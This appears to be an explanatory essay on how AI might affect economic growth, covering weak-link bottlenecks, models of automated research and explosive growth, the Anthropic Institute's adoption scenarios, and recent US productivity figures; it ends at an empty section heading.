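Bayesian Investor's evidence is weaker for physical jobs than for office work, because most of it is about cognitive tasks. He cites the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Some experiments with robots support that assumption. If AI took over all cognitive work by 2030 and robots lagged behind, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a one-time gain of roughly 20 to 50 percent, depending on σ and on what the replaced workers did next. Growth would not reach 30 percent a year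 until robots caught up.

Jones's main reply to predictions of rapid automation is that the last part of a job often takes longest to automate. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later they are still spreading. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. They do much besides reading scans, so software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do the whole job.

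These examples show that automation can be slow even when the technology looks nearly ready, but both involve systems built for a single purpose. A machine that could learn most jobs would remove many weak links at once, which has no historical precedent. Jones takes the possibility seriously. In the San Francisco talk, he described giving an OpenAI model a problem that had taken him a couple of hours at a whiteboard and getting the right answer in five minutes. He said he leaned towards the view that AI would change the economy profoundly over 25 years. In his essay, as quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, he calls the essay's perspective "inherently speculative" and likely to prove wrong in many respects.

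## Whether automating research would make growth explode

Weak links would matter less if AI could also do the research that removes them. Better AI could then do more research, the research would produce better AI, and the extra output would pay for more computers and laboratories. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that such a process would end in an "intelligence explosion". Economists have since worked out under what conditions the loop would speed up or fade.

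### Faster or slower with each round

Suppose an AI company does all its research with 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers, and they need 12 months to make the software twice as efficient. The company can then run 2,000 of them on the same computers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third less than 7. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which economists call a singularity. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research.

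New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers only in the second. Economists describe the difference using the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. It is 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, progress accelerates when *r* is above one.

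### The condition for explosive growth

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this loop to the whole economy. They model a network of research sectors in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can help design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, even if the rate is still far below 30 percent a year.

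The condition covers everything the economy can accumulate, such as software, chip technology and capital. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it with a grid of numbers, *M*. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the percentage by which new additions to stock *i* increase when stock *j* grows by 1 percent. Growth explodes if:

ρ(*M*) > 1

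Here ρ(*M*) is the grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of all the loops acting together.

With only one kind of technology, a fixed number of workers and a constant share of output going to investment, the condition is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the stock of machines, including computers, grows by 1 percent. Output rises directly by *a* percent. Research effort rises by *f* percent, where *f* is the share of research that machines do, so technology eventually improves by *r* × *f* percent and raises output by the same amount. Growth explodes if the total is more than the original 1 percent:

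*a* + *r* × *f* > 1

Above one, each round of investment increases the number of machines by a larger percentage than the last. In the table, *a* is 0.4 before AI arrives, and AI then takes over the same share of workers' tasks in production as in research.

| Share of tasks AI does | *r* | *a* + *r* × *f* | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.52 + 0.20 = 0.72 | Fades |
| 50% | 1 | 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20 | Explodes |
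| 50% | 0.35 | 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88 | Fades |
| 20% | 5 | 0.52 + 1.00 = 1.52 | Explodes |

The return to research, *r*, matters as much as the amount of automation. Growth explodes once AI does 38 percent of tasks if *r* is 1, 11 percent if it is 5, and 63 percent if it is 0.35. Bloom and colleagues' figures show that chip density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it, so *r* for chips is about 5. Their evidence for the economy as a whole implies an *r* of about 0.35, and estimates for AI software are mostly around 1 or a little higher.

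### A singularity within six years

In the full model, growth explodes once AI does 13 percent of tasks in every sector, according to the economists' summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because the returns to chip research have been so high. Just above the 13 percent threshold, growth could still take many decades to explode.

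In their most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means it keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit outside the model.

Much of the result depends on the assumption that software research is fully automated. Because *r* for software is near one, that automation alone brings the loop close to the threshold, and the 5 percent automation elsewhere probably pushes it over. The timescale is short because Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to recent AI progress. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

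The least realistic input is an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks from weak links. With a more realistic value, growth could fade after a promising start. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, and they call their overall finding "a statement about possibility". Fast enough automation could still overcome the bottlenecks, but the six-year figure leaves them out.

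### Why another model finds almost no effect by 2030

Anton Korinek, one of the four economists behind that model, also helped build one with very different results. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then.

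Research in this model receives a fixed share of GDP, with or without AI, so AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy and therefore the research budget. In the extreme scenario, the budget in 2030 is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. With *r* at 0.35, a lasting increase of that size would eventually make the stock of ideas 10 percent larger (1.32 to the power of 0.35 is about 1.10). But ideas take decades to accumulate, so by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

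The 2030 horizon therefore explains much of the contrast with the six-year singularity. Physical work explains some of the rest, because AI in this model can do only cognitive tasks and laboratory work still holds research back. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the feedback that makes growth explode in the other model. In their model, new ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI, whose progress the user sets for each scenario. No choice of inputs can therefore produce growth from self-improving AI, and the economists say their estimate of the research effect is likely a lower bound.

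The budget rule also seems too conservative for the extreme scenario. If AI made research much more productive, companies would probably spend a larger share of their income on it. The result is a reasonable estimate of what a bigger research budget can achieve in four years, but it doesn't help much in judging what would happen if AI did the research itself.

### Steps that have to wait

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the weak-links model) has studied bottlenecks within research. As Cunningham and colleagues describe these bottlenecks, extra computing power for AI researchers becomes less valuable if people still have to do part of the work. If AI does half of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. If AI did that half instantly, the project would still take 50 days.

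Even if AI could do every research task, the need to do some work in sequence would still limit how fast research could go. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one, so extra researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell's example is a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers arrived, because they would have to find, install and test one set of improvements before starting on the next. In growth models, by contrast, a large enough number of researchers can usually make progress arbitrarily fast.

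AI research also has steps that must happen in order. If an advance takes ten successive week-long rounds of experiments, a million AI researchers still need ten weeks. Faster chips would shorten each round, but more chips would only allow more experiments at once. The researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

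Better tools can raise the limit. Simulators let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic has developed software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If that technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, growth explodes later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

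Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably make growth explode. Trammell mainly objects to predictions of when, because past data come from a period when researchers were scarce and can't show how much a million extra researchers would achieve. Hardly anyone has studied this question. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to increasingly large groups of AI agents and measuring how much faster they solve it.

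### How strong the loop is inside AI companies

AI companies report that the loop has already started. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain (METR survey, 2026) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic researchers' own estimates (April 2026) | about 4 times |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times |
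| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times |

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. People overestimate how much time AI saves them, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and OpenAI's figure measures an input to research. Researchers also spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the reported gains with what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They measure AI's abilities with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Making AI software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more people or computers, each point has to raise research productivity by at least:

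1 ÷ (*r* × 6.5)

They set *r* at 1, which gives about 15 percent a point. The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. If research has become four times as productive since then, the gain is 9 percent a point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold increase is too high an estimate and conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating.

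That conclusion could easily be wrong or soon be out of date. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, productivity rose 19 percent per point over those four, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, and one published estimate of *r* for language models, 1.89, would lower it to 8 percent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines this uncertainty. In its model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI takes over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and becomes efficient enough for the same computers to run many more AI researchers. The return for each requirement must exceed one. The central estimate is 3.45 for new tasks, based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements hold in 49 percent of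 the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published evidence.

Small differences in the return to efficiency matter a lot. The next table applies three published estimates to the earlier example, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers and the first doubling takes 12 months.

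| Source of the estimate | Return | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 13.8 months | 50 months |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 11.5 months | 7.6 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 8.7 months | 2 weeks |

Tadepalli's central estimate is an acceleration that would take years to become dramatic. Tadepalli leaves out the need for computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress further. Some improvements to AI software work well only in very large models, so companies might have to build more data centres before benefiting from their AI researchers' discoveries.

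### Research outside AI

AI could improve faster without changing the rest of the economy much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from the broad ones that most businesses need. They expect AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, games and mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. These proofs show that AI can do some of the hardest thinking in research, but they are weak evidence about economic growth because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or patients, and few theorems quickly lead to products.

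Surveys of working scientists are more informative. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. Nearly half used it every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

Seven extra hours in a 40-hour week amount to about 18 percent more research time. If every researcher in the world gained as much and used the time equally well, a return of 0.35 would eventually make technology about 6 percent better than otherwise. Spread over 30 years, this one-time gain would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. A much larger effect would require AI to do most of the research itself.

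The extra hours may also be less productive than the old ones. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Gamble reports that nearly half of the scientists said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages of research and find substantial demand for ways to check what AI produces. Drawing on the same study, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

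AI companies' data on what scientists ask for fit this pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which Benjamin Jones helped lead, also finds uneven use across research tasks in 207,000 sessions. In the ChatGPT study's survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for an AI product. Liao and colleagues also note that gains on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain slow.

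In medicine, slow testing can limit the gains from faster research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI can propose large numbers of candidate drugs, but that testing them is still slow and expensive. Suppose a drug takes five years to design and seven years to test in patients. If AI designed it overnight, patients would still wait seven years. A hundred times as many candidates would produce more medicines only if someone paid for more trials or AI became much better at predicting which drugs would work.

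## How fast firms adopt AI, and whether spending and investment keep up

Forecasters disagree about how long AI will take to reach the firms that could use it. Korinek and colleagues focus on this question and work out how different adoption speeds would affect growth. In their model, faster research plays almost no role before 2030.

The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of an AI company that benefits when people expect a lot from AI. The economists used Anthropic's model Claude to help with research and writing, and they estimate how much work AI affects today partly from data on how people use Claude. In the paper's favour, the economists published all their equations and assigned no probabilities to their scenarios. Acemoglu and the growth sceptic Ben Moll commented on an early version.

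### From assumptions to a forecast

The model starts from the same kind of sum as Acemoglu's:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × adoption × gain per use

Adoption is the share of the work AI can do for which people in fact use it. The gain per use is in logarithms, so 0.30 means about 35 percent more output per hour and 0.80 means a little more than twice as much. With labour's share at 60 percent, the substantial scenario gives:

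0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain from the formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

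Even the modest scenario fits the total TFP gain that Acemoglu expects over ten years into about six, counting from 2024.

GDP rises by more than TFP because the economy adds capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than without AI. Capital's share of income is 40 percent, so this adds about 5.5 percent to output. Adding the 3.1 percent TFP gain from the full solution brings the increase to 8.6 percent, and slightly higher unemployment lowers it to 8.3 percent.

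Some of the new capital is the usual response to higher productivity. The rest comes from automation, because firms need machines to do the tasks people used to do. In the model's three scenarios, AI does 50, 75 and 90 percent of its work without a person.

Growth is fast by 2030 because most of the gains come late. AI's reach and its adoption both follow S-shaped curves, and the model multiplies one by the other. On the extreme curves, in mid-2026 AI does 1.4 percent of the work that people used to do. That share rises to about 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. Half of the TFP gain arrives in 2029. The 15.4 percent figure therefore applies to a single year in which AI spreads very fast, and growth from this source would fade once AI was doing all the office work it could.

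### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the substantial scenario and changes one input at a time to its modest or extreme value. The GDP figures come from solving the model's equations for an economy with full employment, and they leave out the small effect of faster research. The unchanged scenario gives a GDP gain of 8.9 percent.

| Input changed | TFP gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|
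| Tasks affected: 20% or 50% | 2.2% or 5.4% | 5.8% or 15.5% |
| Adoption: 20% or 60% | 1.6% or 4.9% | 4.3% or 13.8% |
| Gain per use: 0.30 or 0.80 | 2.2% or 5.8% | 7.8% or 11.1% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person: 50% or 90% | 3.2% either way | 7.4% or 9.7% |

How widely AI spreads matters more for GDP than how much it improves each task. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker still frees that worker to do something else, so output rises even though the saving is small. But people consume less while paying for the machine, so GDP overstates the benefit of this kind of automation.

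No single change comes close to the extreme scenario's 32.4 percent, which takes wide reach, fast adoption and large gains together.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation.

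The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. They expect people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and expect it to cut the time a suitable task takes by a third. Opinions vary widely, with about 30 percent of respondents expecting AI to save no time on such tasks and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time. Twelve percent say AI can already make a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and 40 percent say it never will.

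When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the paper, gives the GDP figure as 10 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, so the result leaves out most of those who were unsure about any of them.

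Americans were not asked about growth, so the 5 percent figure should not be read as their forecast. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public who did forecast growth gave a median of 2.4 percent for the late 2020s, or 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress. They may have allowed for obstacles that the model ignores, or they may not have worked out what their views on AI implied.

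### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions make its growth figures too low. It has no robots, so electricians and construction workers never become more productive through AI. It also leaves out the spending on data centres that is already adding to demand. Other omissions make the figures too high. The model has no recessions, financial crises or policy responses, and it doesn't account for the sales lost when people who lose their jobs spend less.

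According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the scenarios thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas, both economists, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they list five things that would all have to be true:

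1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

They suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they aren't making a forecast. Moll has also bet money against growth of 15 percent, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms.

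Their baseline would add 2 to 3 percentage points to the usual growth rate, near the top of the middle view. By comparison, the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecasts only 3.5 percent growth for the late 2040s, even if AI progresses rapidly.

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent in a single year with AI doing 30 percent of the work and none of the physical work. Growth that fast therefore doesn't require automation to reach the whole economy, at least for one year. It doesn't require an explosion in general technology either, because faster research contributes almost nothing to the figure. Research still matters to the scenario, which Anthropic says would probably require AI that improves itself. For ten years of growth above 10 percent, though, both economy-wide automation and an explosion in technology look close to necessary, because AI would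 run out of office work and further growth would have to come from robots or new ideas.

### How fast AI is spreading

The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, according to Korinek and colleagues. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32 percent, because large firms use it more. Workers used generative AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms.

The share of work that involves AI is far smaller than the share of firms that use it, because most of those firms use it for only a few things. A company survey that the Clark Center cited in 2025 found that most businesses were still experimenting or running pilots, and only about a third had begun to use AI at scale. Korinek and colleagues put adoption at 10 percent in mid-2026, a judgement based on the Census figures rather than a measurement. They think AI can help with 14 percent of all work, which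 would mean it is in use for about 1.4 percent.

The slow electrification of American factories is a useful comparison for the scenarios' adoption curves:

| Technology | Years from 5 to 50 percent |
|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | about 20 |
| AI, modest scenario | about 13 |
| AI, substantial scenario | about 6 |
| AI, extreme scenario | about 4 |

Even in the modest scenario, AI spreads faster than electric motors did. It spreads more slowly than personal computers, the internet and smartphones, which reached 40 to 50 percent of workers within ten years of entering the mass market, but those figures count anyone who used the technology at all. By a similarly loose count, AI has also spread quickly, with about a third of workers employed at firms that used it three years after ChatGPT came out.

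People who expect faster growth reasonably reply that AI is easier to adopt than electricity was. Factories had to be rebuilt to make good use of electricity, whereas any office with an internet connection can use a new AI model the day it is released, and AI agents can do some of the work of setting it up.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu cites the double-digit growth of countries catching up with richer ones. That growth is better evidence about adoption than about growth at the technological frontier, because catching up mostly means adopting technology that already exists. An American firm that is years behind what AI can do is in a somewhat similar position. But the catching-up countries still needed decades, and they could copy factories that already worked elsewhere, whereas few firms have yet shown what a business rebuilt around AI looks like. The best guess,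 though not a confident one, seems to be a pace between the modest and substantial scenarios.

Differences in adoption also can't explain the whole gap between growth forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect it to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, not far from the 30 percent of work in the extreme scenario. Yet they forecast growth of 3.3 percent a year for the late 2020s, while the scenario averages about 10 percent from mid-2026. Much of the difference must come from what "assist" means. AI in the extreme scenario does nine-tenths of its work alone and more than doubles productivity, whereas an hour of assisted work might include just one question to a chatbot.

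### Spending on things that become cheap

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas uses Luis Garicano's example of artificial light. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen 40,000-fold. People didn't want 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy, and making it even cheaper would hardly affect GDP.

The Anthropic Institute's model already allows for this, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. In the extreme scenario, the work that AI takes over falls from about 16 percent of GDP beforehand to 12 percent by 2030. If its cost then fell another tenfold, the share would drop to about 4 percent. This effect still allows a few years of very fast growth, but then ends them unless AI keeps moving into new kinds of work. Epoch AI's model has a similar elasticity, and growth stays high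 in it because AI does keep moving into new work. Potlogea and Ho were themselves surprised by how quickly explosive growth appeared in that model.

So the second condition is mostly a reason to doubt that a boom would last. Moll and Imas's version of it also covers goods that people want from other people, messy jobs and scarce physical inputs. For those, the answer depends largely on robots.

### Who would buy the output

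Imas also asks what happens if workers lose their wages and the owners of machines already have everything they want. The essay describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where each owner is content with 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200 between them.

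In the essay's simplest model, output depends on how much people spend:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, people together spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. Baseline spending of 38, which doesn't depend on income, then supports an output of 100 (38 ÷ 0.38). If AI cuts workers' share to 5 percent, people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Even if lower prices raise baseline spending to 40, output falls to about 52 (40 ÷ 0.765).

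A drop to 5 percent is extreme, since workers still get 45 percent of income even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. With that share, the same formula gives an output of 83. Total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, so workers as a group could buy about as much, although cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their income. The extra third of GDP all goes to owners of capital, so whether the demand objection holds depends on what they do with it.

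The formula assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. Imas drops that assumption in a second version and finds that, with workers' share at 5 percent, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas still thinks output is unlikely to shrink, because wages probably won't fall that far, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments could give everyone a stake in the machines through a sovereign wealth fund. Imas instead expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, which seems right.

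### Where the capital would come from

Investment is a more serious problem for the extreme scenario than the paper suggests. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so a capital stock 56 percent larger by 2030 means extra capital worth about two years of output:

0.563 × 3.5 ≈ 2.0

That is roughly $65 trillion at 2025 prices. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take more than half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. The substantial scenario would take about 14 percent of GDP a year, and the modest one about 2 percent.

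For comparison, the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites an estimate that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion by 2030. *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports that Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to account for more than half of American net investment by 2028. But net investment in the model's economy without AI is only about 7 percent of GDP, so even that share would fall far short.

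Korinek and colleagues reason that most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance from all over the world and build in a year or two. They assume that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. That is half of a long-run estimate based on work by Moll and two co-authors, in which the adjustment takes decades. It is still a large response to expect by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply.

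They also tested other values:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its return | Extreme scenario: GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

If the economy added no extra capital, GDP would rise only about as much as TFP, and growth in 2029 would be around 8 percent. So on these assumptions, double-digit growth depends on an investment boom as well as AI.

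The best reply is that AI may need much less capital than this. In the extreme scenario, a machine does a dollar's worth of human work for about 45 cents. If AI could do it for 5 cents, the same work would need much less hardware. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Workers who moved to other jobs would still need tools and buildings, but the total would be far below $65 trillion.

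Investors also have to believe they will be paid back. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the $1 trillion that large technology companies are betting on AI. If the gains arrive later than expected, investors could cut spending just when it would have to multiply for the fast scenarios to happen. The IMF warns that energy shortages could also delay AI's spread.

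### Cyberattacks and regulation

The fourth condition is the easiest to relax. If an attack shut down a tenth of the economy for a month, the loss would be less than 1 percent of a year's output and mostly temporary, so growth could still reach 12 percent. Repeated attacks would do more harm by making firms and governments cautious, for example if every bank required a person to approve whatever its AI did. In the extreme scenario, lowering adoption from 60 to 40 percent cuts the TFP gain from 14.4 to 9.6 percent.

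Regulation would be a similar constraint. Planning rules slow housing, permits delay power lines, and new drugs need years of trials. Cheaper computing did little to shorten these delays. Professions also use the law to protect their work, which is one reason nurse practitioners took decades to win the right to prescribe.

People who expect explosive growth answer that competition between countries would make it hard to keep restricting AI. If one country allowed AI everywhere and grew 10 percent a year while another held it back and grew 2 percent, the first economy would double in size relative to the second in about nine years. Few governments would accept that for long. Erdil and Besiroglu's example of England's failed ban on exporting machinery supports this argument, but the ban lasted until the 1840s. A rule that delayed AI for ten years would barely change a forecast for 2100, but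 it could be enough to make Moll and Imas right about the next 10 to 15 years.

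## What the productivity and investment figures show so far

American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the years before, but AI seems to explain little of the change so far. In an analysis mostly finished in June 2026 and published in November, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had small effects on national productivity. They trace the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, and they expect most job market changes to come later.

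### A pickup that began before AI spread

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows that output per hour outside farming grew 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to September, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so some of the increase is a return to normal after an unusually slow decade.

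International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports a breakdown by the San Francisco Fed. Business output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 but below the 3.3 percent of the computer boom. Extra capital and heavier use of existing workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution, and so account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point increase. The other 0.4 points could include the effects of AI, better-trained workers and every other kind of innovation.

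AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase, according to a rough calculation. An extra percentage point of growth a year since early 2023 makes output per hour about 3.3 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were using AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. For AI to produce the entire gain, that work would have to be more than ten times as productive as before. If the true share were 7 percent, a 60 percent improvement in its productivity would be enough, so the conclusion depends on an adoption figure that nobody has measured well.

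Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent in the July–September quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, which looks much more dramatic because it shows what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year. Output grew at the same annual rate, while hours worked did not change. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier.

Revisions can also be large. The Bureau first put growth in the latest quarter at 3.6 percent. In March 2026, it lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised productivity even though output was unchanged. It then put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. The Bureau must have lowered that figure since, because 4.9 percent is now the fastest rate since 2020.

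### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the productivity gains from AI had begun to appear. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). Revised data had lowered the estimate of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, yet the economy kept growing. Brynjolfsson concluded that firms were moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The Decoder notes that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

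By one measure, his growth figure was close to the official one. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reports Bureau figures showing that productivity rose 2.8 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The 2025 average was only 2.2 percent above the 2024 average. The pattern he described continued in the third quarter of 2026, when employers added just 63,000 jobs a month despite rapid growth, according to Mutikani (2026) in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

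The improvement in productivity is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because output also rises faster than employment when firms use their existing staff and equipment more intensively. The San Francisco Fed finds that this and extra investment explain much of the improvement.

Industry figures give Brynjolfsson's case more support. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker in these industries rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. It rose 2.2 percent in the whole economy.

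The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers but produces roughly 6 percent of GDP, so its extra 6 points of growth would add almost 0.4 points to national productivity growth, a noticeable amount. But the sector includes data centres, whose expensive equipment lets them produce a lot with few staff. Some of the 13.7 percent probably reflects companies selling AI rather than customers working better with it.

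If AI were making its users more productive, other industries that can use it heavily should also be pulling ahead. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services as well as information. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so something other than AI probably explains the faster growth.

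Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found a more positive result in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raises industries' productivity and reduces the inputs they need. The result is less robust when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread, which is a serious weakness because timing is the main way to distinguish AI from the other explanations.

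### Growth from building AI

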